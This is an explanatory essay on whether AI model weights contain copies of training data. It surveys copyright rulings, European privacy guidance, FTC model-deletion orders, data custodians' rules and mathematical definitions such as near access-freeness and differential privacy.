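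The difficulty was showing substantial similarity. At a hearing in *Kadrey*, the judge imagined putting Meta's model next to a book by the comedian Sarah Silverman and being told they were similar. *the rare bug is an existential threat*, a blog post, quotes him as saying, "That makes my head explode when I try to understand that." His written decision called the claim "nonsensical".

These decisions rule out only the claim that training on a work is enough to make the model a derivative work. In 2024 the *Andersen* judge let the artists proceed with a revised complaint, which alleged that the image generator contained compressed copies of their work. Proving that allegation requires evidence that the model's weights contain copies of particular works.

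*Shadow Derivatives* goes further than the judges and argues that weights fall outside the derivative-work doctrine because they are functional, not expressive. This argument is persuasive for a model that has learned the charging rule, but too broad for one that can recite a novel, because a functional file can also contain someone's expression. Copyright has protected computer programs for decades even though they are functional.

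The Copyright Office took a position between these two in its May 2025 report, which said that whether a model's weights infringe depends on whether the model has retained a substantial amount of protected expression from the work in question. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cited no cases for treating whatever the weights contain as a legal copy. When Lemley and Cooper wrote, US courts had not yet decided the point, but two European courts had.

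### Song lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

GEMA, a German society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics largely intact in response to simple prompts asking for them. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich found that the lyrics were in the training data, and that the outputs were too long and too close to the originals to be a coincidence. It concluded that the model itself contained reproductions of the lyrics, and that the outputs were further reproductions.

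EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", so it didn't matter to the court that the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread across the weights. OpenAI relied on an exception that lets companies copy works to analyse them for patterns. The court held that the exception covers copies made for the analysis but not lyrics that stay in the finished model. It also held OpenAI, rather than the users, responsible for the outputs, as the users' prompts had been simple.

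One week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, which took place outside the United Kingdom. It relied instead on a rule against importing an "infringing copy", which can include an article that would have infringed if someone had made it in the UK. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion qualified because its developer had copied photographs to make it, whether or not the weights still contained them.

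The judge accepted that the rule could apply to something intangible, such as a downloaded model, but held that an article that has never contained a copy can't be an infringing copy. The better reason for finding that the model wasn't one is that Getty's argument didn't depend on showing that any particular photograph could be recovered from the weights. According to a passage in the judgment that Lemley and Cooper quote, the weights also "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images. That would be a poor reason by itself, because an ordinary JPEG file doesn't directly store pixel values either. It stores the strengths of a set of standard patterns, from which software calculates the pixels.

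The two rulings therefore conflict less than they appear to. GEMA had evidence that the model had output nine specific texts, while Getty relied on how its opponent had made the model. Both results could be right for the same model, since Llama 3.1 70B can recite *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim*. The courts do disagree about what a model is in general. The London judge described weights as only learned patterns, which would be wrong for a model that can recite *Harry Potter*.

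Lemley and Cooper note that the Munich decision is under appeal, and Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. GEMA has also sued Suno, which generates finished songs, in Munich. The comparison in that case is harder, because the court has to decide how similar two melodies are instead of matching words. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complained that Google's chatbot had summarized an article about a singer's plan to keep dolphins near Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court asked the EU Court of Justice, whose answers also bind German judges, whether training a chatbot reproduces the works it trains on, and whether the provider is responsible when an answer repeats part of an article.

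### How easy extraction has to be

The US statute defines a copy as an object in which a work is "fixed" so that someone can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary "with the aid of a machine or device". A novel on a hard disk qualifies, although the disk holds only magnetic marks. Lemley and Cooper point out that a work is "fixed" only if its author authorized the fixation, so the definition, read literally, excludes pirated copies. Courts ignore this, and Lemley and Cooper conclude that the statute's text can't settle whether a model is a copy.

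Lemley and Cooper compare models with other software. Microsoft Word contains every letter of *Hamlet*, but nobody would call it a copy of the play, because a user has to type in the whole text to get it out. The video game *No Man's Sky* generates each planet when a player arrives, and they expect that a court would not treat unvisited planets as already fixed in the game. By contrast, when Llama 3.1 70B reproduces *Harry Potter*, the user supplies only the opening words, so the rest must come from the model.

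Lemley and Cooper expect courts to apply a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work if it is straightforward to extract the work from it. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B contains copies of *Harry Potter* and *1984* but not of *Sandman Slim*. They think a model probably does not contain a work that emerges only after thousands of attempts, because such a model holds the ingredients of the work, and "a collection of ingredients is not an end product".

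Their main argument for this is that a model can produce more distinct texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. If an infringing passage appears once in 1,000 attempts, nobody would say that the model had stored the other 999 outputs, so it seems odd to say that it had stored that one.

They also give a reason to doubt this argument. Suppose the passage has a probability of 0.1 percent and each of the other 999 outputs has a probability of 0.000001 percent. The passage is then 100,000 times as likely as any of them, and only training on the passage could plausibly explain that difference. Beam search, which keeps track of several of the most probable continuations instead of choosing one word at a time, will often find such a passage with a single prompt, while random sampling can take about 1,000 attempts.

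A court that adopted the functional test would have to decide whose attempts to extract a work count. A chatbot customer usually can't run beam search and may also face filters, while anyone who downloads the weights can choose the extraction method. If the test is based on ordinary use, the contractor could pass it by keeping its teacher model behind a filtered chatbot, but fail it by publishing the same model's weights.

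Haviv and colleagues would avoid this problem by applying copyright law to a model's output. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a recognizable image appears only after a separate program interprets the signals. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate program, since the model itself generates the text, and that careful experiments rule out the prompt as the source of the text. They are right that the information is in the model, but it doesn't follow that the law should call it a copy before anyone sees it, which is Haviv and colleagues' concern.

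The functional test gives a clearer result for the contractor's student model, which probably memorized little of the reports' wording. An examiner should still look for close paraphrases learned from the teacher. A close paraphrase of a novel or a poem can infringe, though one of a dry test report rarely would.

### Lemley and Cooper's doubts about their own answer

Lemley and Cooper describe the functional test as the most likely outcome under current law, but not the best one. Unless a defence applied, a copy inside a model would infringe even if no user ever saw it. A model's legal status could also change without any change to the model, because researchers keep finding better extraction methods, which may make a work easy to extract next year even if it can't be extracted now.

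The test would be hardest on developers who publish their weights. A company that runs its model on its own computers makes a limited number of copies, but every download of a published model would be a new copy of each book in it. Lemley and Cooper see no policy reason for treating published models as more harmful than private ones. The remedies are also severe, since courts can order infringing copies destroyed and unlearning is not a reliable alternative.

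Courts could soften these results with existing doctrines. They might treat a copy that is very hard to extract as trivial, as one court did with a pinball machine in the background of a film. Lemley and Cooper admit that this would extend the doctrine, and cite a study that found the argument usually fails. Courts could also decide that a copy in the weights is fair use if it only helps the model write new text. After Ross, that defence looks weaker for a developer whose model competes directly with the work.

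According to the newsletter Writers Bloc, Lemley and Cooper would ideally like Congress to rewrite the statute so that copyright applies only when a person sees the work, but they suspect that lobbying would make matters worse if Congress reopened the Copyright Act. Under their ideal rule, Thomson Reuters would have had no copyright claim against Ross, because Ross's customers saw only public judicial opinions. This would be true even though Ross was a competitor that trained on the work of Thomson Reuters' editors and took some of its customers.

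## What do regulators and data custodians require of models trained on protected data?

Regulators and data custodians, the organizations that hold sensitive data and decide who may use it, have written their own rules for models trained on that data. They can't wait for a court to rule when, for example, a hospital has to decide whether a researcher may take a trained model home. Some rules lift restrictions on a model once nobody can extract the data from it, while others restrict a model because of its training data, regardless of how much of that data it retained.

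### When Europe treats a model as anonymous

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers information about any identifiable person but not anonymous information. If technicians signed the battery reports, a model trained on them may contain personal data. Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, how to tell whether a model contains personal data.

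The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that regulators must judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set directly from the weights or obtain it by prompting the model, even by accident. This likelihood must be "insignificant" for every person in the data. A low average is not enough, because a model that memorized little overall could still have memorized one person's details, as Llama 3.1 70B did with *1984*.

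The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant". Regulators should consider the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time required and the available technology. That would exclude an attack that takes impossibly long, but would surely include one that costs a few dollars.

The developer has to supply the evidence. Regulators should look at how the developer chose and filtered its sources, whether it used training methods that limit the influence of any one record, and how well the model resisted attacks such as extraction and membership inference. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the kind of attack tested. The EDPB also mentions the ratio of training data to weights, which is weak evidence about any single record.

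A privacy regulator can act against a developer without extracting anything from its model. If the documents don't show that the developer took effective measures, the regulator can find that the developer broke its duty to demonstrate compliance. This differs greatly from trade-secret law, under which xAI lost because it had no facts showing that OpenAI had used its secrets.

### Hamburg's objection

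Hamburg's privacy regulator had taken the opposite view in July 2024, arguing in HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. Its example is the name Mia Müller, which a model splits into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training makes "Mü" more likely to be followed by "ller" than by "he", which would form "Mühe", the German word for effort. The regulator considers this a fact about language rather than about a woman called Mia Müller.

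This is true of a common name by itself. But if a model completes "The technician who signed report 4,417 was" with the technician's name, and a model trained without the report does not, the first model's weights contain information about her, even though no single token does. A text file also stores only a number for each character, yet it can contain information about a person. The EDPB more convincingly holds that information can relate to a person even in a form only a machine can read.

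Hamburg's argument about effort is better. An attacker needs skill and usually the original training data to check whether an output is real or invented. The attack may also be illegal in Germany. The regulator discounts a well-known extraction that cost about $200 because that sum covered the queries but not the experts' time. However, someone who already knows Müller could check an answer about her without seeing the training data. The effort required also varies enormously between models, which is a reason to judge each one separately.

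The disagreement affects what Müller can demand. Hamburg holds that she can ask a company to correct or erase what its chatbot says about her, but that she has no rights over the weights. It also holds that a company may use a model that someone else trained unlawfully.

The European Data Protection Board would allow a company to use a model unlawfully trained on personal data only in some cases. If the model still contains personal data, the unlawful training can make its later use unlawful too, and a company that adopts the model should check, for example, whether the data came from a leak. The law firm Simmons & Simmons warns in *Do LLMs actually store data?* that such checks would take considerable effort. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer restricts its use.

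A developer could train a model unlawfully and try to keep the benefit by making the model anonymous, but regulators can still punish the original training. They can fine the developer or order it to erase some or all of the dataset, or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, so a regulator may accept retraining instead.

### Testing a model and fencing it in

*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), by France's regulator CNIL, lists signs that a model may have memorized personal data, including duplicates, rare records, fine-tuning on personal data and many weights relative to the amount of data. In most cases the developer then has to attack its own model, starting with the easiest methods.

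In the CNIL's example, a hospital takes a language model trained on public text and fine-tunes it on medical reports after removing the patients' names. Simple prompts extract personal data from the public text but none from the reports. The hospital can either treat the medical data as equally easy to extract or try stronger attacks to find out how exposed the reports are, but it can't assume the reports are safe just because simple prompts extracted nothing from them.

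A model that fails can still be part of a system whose use falls outside the GDPR if users cannot access the weights and the system blocks or alters revealing outputs well enough to withstand attacks. The contractor might therefore offer its teacher model through a filtered chatbot but not publish the weights. Lemley and Cooper's functional test for copyright could lead to the same result.

A conclusion that a model is anonymous can stop being valid if a new attack extracts personal data from it. The provider may then have to report a data breach within 72 hours, and the CNIL can require the provider to retrain or withdraw the model. A provider that tested properly and could not have foreseen the attack is not necessarily at fault.

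### The same model in different hands

In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it (Joshi, Brookes and Young, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*, 2026). The case was not about AI, but it changed the legal background to all this guidance.

The EDPB applied the ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). Under the guidelines, whether data is personal depends on who holds it and what they can find out. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with numbers, keeps the key, and gives the records to an independent developer. A model trained on the records reveals that patient 4417 has a rare blood disease. The model contains personal data for the hospital, but perhaps not for a developer that has no realistic way to identify the patient.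 It does contain personal data for the developer if the developer is likely to pass it to someone who can identify the patient. The same is true if the developer works on the hospital's behalf, because the hospital's knowledge then counts for both.

Contract terms that forbid customers from attacking a model can support technical protection but can't replace it. The EDPB accepts that a law against a method of identification can make people unlikely to use that method, but it doesn't treat a contract as equivalent to a law.

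The guidelines also include a counterfactual test for when it is unclear whether a conclusion about John Smith comes from his own data. The examiner removes all of his records and produces the anonymized data again. If the same conclusion follows just as well, it came from information about people in general. The EDPB's simplest example is the statement "Green is a popular colour". Someone might infer from it that Connor likes green, but the statement isn't about Connor.

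Privacy law therefore doesn't restrict most patterns that are spread across many people's data. A bank may learn from old loans which kinds of borrower tend not to repay, and apply that to a new customer, without making the old data personal. A pattern like the charging rule would pass easily. But it is impractical to retrain a large model once for every person in its data, so the EDPB lets a developer show instead that the conclusion could have come from general knowledge.

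Membership inference matters more here than it did for the battery maker, because the fact that someone is in a dataset can be private. An attacker who can tell that Alex's record was in a rowing club's dataset knows that Alex is a member. With a cancer clinic's dataset, the same attack would reveal a diagnosis.

### The proposed EU rule on leftover data

The EU is also revising the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council, which represents the member governments, settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and rejected the European Commission's attempt to narrow the definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The package is not yet law, and the European Parliament does not expect to agree its own position until February 2027.

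The Council's text would let developers train on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as health records, which is allowed in training data only as an unintended remnant. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

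This approach would accept suppression as a fallback when removal fails. It suits a company that runs its own chatbot. A developer that publishes its weights would have more trouble, because recipients can switch off a filter, and sharing weights that contain health records looks like giving the records to third parties.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has used a much blunter rule. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos. According to the FTC, Everalbum misled users about face recognition and combined millions of faces from their photos with public datasets to develop its recognition software. The order required Everalbum to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users.

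That is a source test, so Everalbum could not keep a model by showing that no face was recoverable from it or that most of the training data was public. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, called the order "an important course correction" because earlier settlements had let companies keep algorithms built on data they should not have had.

The FTC used almost the same wording in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. WW also paid $1.5 million. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, agreed to delete images from the system and the "data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part" from them. A 2024 order against the antivirus company Avast covered algorithms that its subsidiary had derived from customers'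 browsing records.

The differences in wording could matter for distillation. The contractor developed its teacher using the battery reports, but it could argue that it developed the student using only the teacher's answers. "Derived in part" covers the student more clearly, because the teacher's answers draw on what it learned from the reports. No court has had to settle such an argument under these orders, because the companies agreed to them.

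The words "in part" are also very broad. If one child's record were among a million others, the Kurbo wording would cover the whole model, even if the record had made no measurable difference. The EDPB's approach is fairer in such a case because the regulator weighs the seriousness of the breach and the cost of the remedy. But the FTC's approach doesn't require anyone to measure what the model retained, and it removes the profit from collecting data unlawfully. It works best where a model was trained mainly on unlawfully collected data, as Kurbo's was.

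### A settlement that left the models alone

The largest copyright settlement over AI training requires much less destruction. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the downloaded files and the copies made from them, but not any model.

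The judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not, so the authors' remaining claim was about how Anthropic had obtained and kept the files. After the settlement, Anthropic is in a similar position to the contractor that returned the reports. It no longer has the documents, but the model weights are unchanged, including any text they memorized. The authors gave up claims about past training but kept any claims about what the models output.

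An FTC-style order would have required Anthropic to delete its main products. The authors might not have gained much from that, since a deleted model earns no revenue from which to pay them.

### Health records and genomes

Custodians of medical data can set conditions before anyone trains a model. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives approved researchers access to human genomic data for specified projects. In a 2025 notice on generative AI, the NIH told them not to share generative models trained on this data outside the approved project or keep the models after the project ends. It was concerned that such models could leak the data.

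PhysioNet, which distributes hospital records for research, is slightly more permissive. It asks researchers to treat models trained on its restricted records as sensitive and to share them only through PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the records, so only people who could get the original records can get the models. Researchers can also breach the agreement by sending records to an outside chatbot, even if they don't train a model, because PhysioNet treats this as sharing the records with a third party.

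British custodians more often check the model. Many hold health records in secure research environments, where researchers can analyse the data but can't take it out. Staff inspect every result before it leaves. They can check a table fairly easily by looking for rows that describe only two or three patients, but a file of model weights is much harder to check.

In 2022 the British project GRAIMATTER published recommendations for models trained on protected data. It warned that some kinds of model contain training records by design. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, predicts a patient's outcome by finding the most similar patients in its training data, so it has to store those patients' records. Anyone who receives the model file has the records without needing to attack the model. For other models, GRAIMATTER recommended simulated attacks before release and legal agreements with the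 people who receive the model. A later project, SACRO, developed software to help staff with these checks.

The British approach gives researchers a reason to protect privacy, because a model that leaks less is more likely to be approved for release. The NIH ban applies no matter how careful the researcher is. The NIH's caution is still defensible for genomes. A patient can't replace a leaked genome, which also reveals information about relatives, and a published model can't be recalled when somebody invents a better attack. But a permanent ban would be hard to justify for a model with strong privacy guarantees for each record.

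### Market data

Financial exchanges are less concerned about secrecy than about losing subscriptions. Cboe, which runs several US stock and options exchanges, sets conditions on derived data in its terms, as EMMI and TP ICAP do in their licences. It must not be possible to readily reverse-engineer the original prices from the derived data, or to use it to create "a reasonable facsimile or substitute" for them.

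Suppose a firm trains a model on a year of Cboe's prices. If the model estimates how risky a share will be next month, it probably meets both conditions. If the model instead uses free data from elsewhere to estimate the current price to within a cent, traders might cancel their Cboe subscriptions. It would then fail the substitution test, although it would pass a content test because nobody could reconstruct the original prices from its weights.

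Privacy rules have no equivalent condition. A privacy regulator would welcome a model that replaces a hospital's records for most research purposes without revealing anything about a patient.

### Classified and hazardous knowledge

Under US rules, rewording classified information does not declassify it. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, defines derivative classification as "incorporating, paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form information that is already classified". Anyone who does this has to carry the original markings over to the new document. A summary that conveys the same information as a secret report is therefore just as secret, even if the two share no sentences. The output of a model trained on secret reports could easily fall under this definition.

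The order predates modern language models and doesn't mention model weights. On a cautious reading, a model trained on secret reports is itself secret, because someone might extract the information from it. The Pentagon's plan to train such models only in secure environments fits that reading. A student model distilled from it would then need its own review, because its answers could restate information from the reports.

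The order also covers patterns, which most of the other rules do not restrict. An official may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a sensitive connection that none of them reveals alone. Suppose the battery maker's cells power a submarine. No single test report is secret, but all 20,000 together might show how long the submarine can stay submerged. A model could learn this before any official had noticed the connection and classified it.

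The rule for nuclear weapons is even stricter. The Atomic Energy Act covers information about their design wherever it comes from, unless the government has declassified it. In 1979 the government obtained a temporary court order against the magazine *The Progressive* over an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had based on unclassified sources. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Under this kind of rule, independent discovery is no defence, so a developer could not avoid the restrictions by proving that its model had trained only on public physics.

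The United States briefly had a rule for hazardous biology that depended on the type of training data. A 2023 executive order told developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10^23 computing operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2026, researchers proposed Biosecurity Data Levels in *Science*, which would tighten access to the small share of biological data that would most help someone design a dangerous pathogen. This would restrict the data before training begins, but a model might still learn the same thing from data that remains open, as Moonshot found with hacking.

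### One model under seven rules

The rules differ most over a model that reveals nothing about any individual record but is good enough to replace the original data. The table shows how each rule would treat such a model if the rule covered its training data.

| Rule | Main test | Is the model free? |
|---|---|---|
| EDPB opinion | Content | Yes, but regulators can still punish unlawful training |
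| FTC deletion orders | Source | No |
| NIH notice on generative models | Source | No |
| PhysioNet terms | Source | Only for people with access to the original records |
| British output checks | Content | Yes, if it passes |
| Cboe licence | Content and substitution | No, because it replaces the data |
| Derivative classification | Content, including paraphrase | Only if it conveys no classified information |

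More than one rule can apply to the same model. If the battery reports contained technicians' names and licensed metal prices, the contractor could satisfy the EDPB and still owe the exchange a fee. Better privacy protection for the technicians wouldn't remove that fee, because the exchange would object to how well the model predicts prices.

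## Can independence from a piece of data be defined mathematically?

The European Data Protection Board's test for John Smith compares a conclusion drawn from a dataset with the conclusion that would follow without his records. Computer scientists and economists have turned the same idea into several precise definitions. All compare the real model with one trained without a particular item, but they vary in how much difference they allow and whether that limit applies to the model's outputs or to the model itself. The strongest definition can protect the battery recipe, but it can protect the charging rule only by keeping the contractor's model from learning it.

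### Outputs that need a particular work

Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose that an output infringes a work if the AI system could not have generated it without that work in its training data. Suppose a system can output any number between the shortest and longest battery life in the reports it was trained on. If the two longest are 1,100 and 1,200 cycles, an output of 1,150 depends on the 1,200-cycle report. An output of 700 doesn't depend on any single report, as long as at least two reports are below 700.

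Liang and Lu prove that this dependence on single works vanishes as the collection grows, if extremely unusual works are rare enough. If such works keep appearing, some outputs may always depend on one of them. The test would help the battery maker little, because the charging rule doesn't depend on any single report.

A yes-or-no test also works poorly for language models, because they give almost every possible text some tiny probability. A model that never saw the recipe could still write it by chance, so a usable definition has to compare how likely the two models are to write it.

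### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a definition they call near access-freeness. For each copyrighted work, they compare the real model with a "safe" model trained without access to that work. The real model passes at level k if, for every prompt, it is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to produce any given output. Adding up all the outputs that would count as copies gives this bound:

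chance that the real model copies ≤ 2^k × chance that the safe model copies

With k = 10, the factor is 1,024. If the safe model would write a certain passage once in a trillion attempts, the real model can write it at most about once in a billion.

One way to build such a model is to split the training data in half, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each half. For every work, at least one of the two models was trained without it. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outputs add up to 100 percent.

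Suppose the first model was trained on the battery recipe and, for a certain prompt, writes the recipe 90 percent of the time and "I don't know" 10 percent of the time. The second model, which was not trained on the recipe, writes it once in a million attempts and "I don't know" half the time. The smaller probability is one in a million for the recipe and 10 percent for "I don't know". Rescaling multiplies both by about ten, so the combined model writes the recipe about once in 100,000 attempts.

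Near access-freeness restricts what a model outputs, not what its weights contain. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model could store its entire training set and still meet the definition, as long as its outputs were never too similar to that data. The definition is therefore little use to a contractor that publishes a model's weights, since anyone could fine-tune the model and change what it outputs.

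### How a model can pass and still copy

Cohen (2026) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a near access-free model can reproduce its training data word for word. In one proof, the training method builds a lookup table that links a description of each work's ideas to its full text. A user who describes a children's book of rhyming advice about life might then get all of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, even though copyright doesn't protect the ideas in the prompt.

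The battery example shows why combining two models doesn't prevent this. Suppose the first model now writes the recipe every time. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is then one in a million for the recipe and zero for every other output, so rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1 gives the recipe a probability of 100 percent. The bound still holds, but only because k for that prompt has risen to about 20, and 2^20 is about a million.

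A low limit on k for all prompts would rule this out, but Cohen's other proof shows that a fixed limit can fail too. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a coin flip, 0 or 1. The real model answers prompt 1 with the first bit of its training data, prompt 2 with the second bit, and so on. Each answer is only twice as likely as under the safe model, so k is 1. Yet a user could recover a one-kilobyte recipe with about 8,000 prompts. If the limit on k is lower, the model can give the correct bit slightly more often than the wrong one, and the user can repeat each prompt and take the more common answer.

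Cohen calls a training method tainted if one fixed procedure can extract a close copy of some training work, with more than 99 percent probability, from a model trained on any dataset. The procedure is given only a work's unprotected ideas and nothing about how the works express them, so the user can't be to blame for the copying. In Cohen's view, a definition that permits tainted models does not provide real copyright protection.

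Both proofs use training methods designed to fail, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still help in ordinary use. But he also describes an experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image generator with this kind of protection. Prompting it with a picture's original caption produced an infringing image in 0.40 percent of attempts, or 13.64 percent when the closest match was chosen from repeated attempts. Specially written prompts raised these rates to 8.52 and 77.36 percent. The experiment is strong but not conclusive evidence of a practical weakness, because the researchers had altered the protection method.

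### A limit can be too loose to matter

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a practical method based on the same comparison. It combines a safe model with a stronger, riskier one and limits how far each token's probabilities can move from the safe model's. In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, Vijayavallabh (2026) found that, at the recommended setting, the limit did not rule out copying for any of the 758 protected passages tested.

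The limit is measured in nats, which work like bits but with a factor of e, about 2.718, instead of 2. The recommended limit is 3 nats per token, or 600 for a 200-token answer. The safe model's probability of writing a given 50-token protected passage is typically e^−159.8. An allowance of 160 nats is enough to raise that probability to 1, so a limit of 600 gives no guarantee against copying the passage. The method might still prevent copying in practice, but the certificate doesn't show that.

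Vijayavallabh's alternative is to have the safe model write several answers and let any other program choose one. With 64 candidates, the chosen answer is at most 64 times as likely to be a copy as a single answer from the safe model. The contractor could have a public model write 64 answers about batteries and let the teacher pick the best. Each pick would pass on at most 6 bits of information, because 2^6 = 64. The leaked information adds up over many answers, though, and the method can't produce anything the public model wouldn't write. Vijayavallabh also found that good safe models are scarce. The largest openly licensed one that passed his checks was Comma-7B, which is far behind the best current models.

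### Cohen's clean-room definition

Cohen's replacement follows the logic of clean-room development, but applies it to the model's user. It compares what she would produce with the real model and with one that never had access to a given work:

1. Take a user with everything she already knows. She may send any number of prompts and edit the results.
2. For each copyrighted work, remove from the training data the work itself and everything derived from it, such as translations and parodies, and train a model on the rest.
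3. Find the chance that her final product, made with this model, is substantially similar to the removed work or to any other protected work missing from the data. If it is at most β for every work, she counts as blameless at level β.
4. Give her the real model. Her chance of copying any protected work must now be at most κ.

A training method is (κ, β)-clean if it keeps every such user's risk at or below κ. The definition doesn't protect someone who pastes a novel into the prompt and asks for it back, because she would copy with either model. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β of one in a million or one in a billion, but nobody, including the user, can check this. The definition rules out tainted training under mild assumptions, and it covers what the user learns from all her prompts combined.

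Cohen proves that a training method with a property called differential privacy meets this definition if the dataset contains no second source of any protected work.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a training guarantee that limits how much any single record can change the resulting model. It dates from 2006, long before today's large language models. Let M be the training program, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

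Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S could be the set of models that name the right additive when asked. A small ε means that training with the recipe report makes such a model only slightly more likely than training without it. δ allows a small additional difference in probability and is zero in the examples below.

Developers usually achieve this by limiting each record's effect on the weights and adding random noise. In the two-weight battery model, the first report's slopes were both −800, which together form an arrow about 1,131 units long. If the limit is 100, the program shortens the arrow to 100 units, so each slope becomes about −71. It sums the shortened slopes from a large batch of reports, adds noise, and then updates the weights. The noise makes it hard to tell whether any one report was in the batch.

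Suppose ε = 1 and the recipe appears in one report. If someone using a model trained without that report would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the recipe, their chance with the contractor's model is at most e times that, or about 2.7 in a million. The contractor's model can therefore reveal almost nothing about the recipe.

Now suppose a secret appears in 20 reports. Removing one report can change the probability by up to a factor of e, so removing all 20 can change it by up to a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. Multiplying one in a million by that factor gives a limit of 485. No probability can exceed 1, so this bound rules nothing out. The same is true with as few as 14 reports.

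The charging rule appears in thousands of reports, so the guarantee covers the recipe but not the rule. A bound too weak to rule out learning doesn't prove that the model has learned the rule, but a useful model probably would. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) describes the same contrast in a language model that Google trained privately from the start. The model essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but it can generally supply a fact that appears in many.

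The contractor could extend the guarantee to the charging rule by treating all 20,000 reports as a single record. But the finished model would then have to behave almost as if it had never trained on any of them, so the contractor would gain almost nothing from borrowing them.

Unlike near access-freeness, differential privacy covers whatever people do with the model later. Prompting it thousands of times, fine-tuning it, rounding its weights or distilling it can't weaken the guarantee, provided nobody uses the original reports again. A student model trained only on the answers of a differentially private teacher model has the same guarantee.

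### The price of covering every work

Cohen's theorem turns this guarantee about single records into one about copying. If the dataset gives access to N protected works and no two records derive from the same one, the user's risk is at most

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

For the battery maker's 20,000 reports, with ε = 1 and β of one in a billion, κ is about 1 in 18,000. The risk grows with N because the proof adds up the chances of copying each work. Cohen calls this sum too pessimistic, since a realistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat.

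The requirement quickly becomes stricter as the collection grows. For 200,000 works and ε = 5, a user who accepts a 10 percent risk would need a β of about three in a billion. Cohen's own illustration sets β at one in a million, about 300 times larger than the formula allows.

Duplicates weaken the guarantee and are easy to miss. Google's *VaultGemma* technical report (2025) gives an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. But some documents could enter the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. For information in seven sequences, the factor is e^14, or about 1.2 million, so the bound no longer limits the chance of revealing a one-in-a-million secret. Most sources supplied fewer than three copies of a document, but the contractor would still need to search for every copy of the recipe, including paraphrases in other reports.

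### Where the mathematics and the law differ

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that these definitions are both too strict and too lenient for copyright. They are too strict because copyright lets people use a work's facts and ideas, quote it, or parody it. Near access-freeness would suppress a good parody, because the parody depends heavily on the original and a model that never saw the original would be unlikely to write it.

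These mathematical definitions are too lenient because a model can learn protected expression from another source. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the singer Prince, and Andy Warhol made 16 works from her photograph. A model trained only on Warhol's portraits could produce an image that infringes Goldsmith's copyright. Adding or removing her photograph might not change the output, so a test that removed only the photograph would miss the copying.

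Cohen agrees with both points but says he isn't trying to replace copyright law. He wants conditions sufficient to prevent copying, so he can accept a test that is too strict but not one that is too lenient. His rule against second sources deals with the Warhol problem by allowing only one of the 17 images in the dataset. His approach works well for a developer that wants to stay safe. It wouldn't help a court decide whether a model that fails the test has infringed, because the model might have failed by lawfully using facts or ideas.

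Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023) object in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* that near access-freeness misreads the law. You can't defend copying one work by saying you would otherwise have copied the same thing from somewhere else. For example, the contractor can't excuse copying a paragraph from a battery report by showing that a model trained without the report would have copied the paragraph from a trade magazine.

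Cohen, too, concedes that if a model has trained on a work and produces a close copy, the developer had access to the work, whatever another model might have produced. Near access-freeness offers protection only by making such copies unlikely. A developer can therefore use these definitions to reduce the risk before releasing a model, but not to excuse a copy afterwards. Similarly, trade-secret law protects a company that could have discovered a secret independently only if it actually did so.

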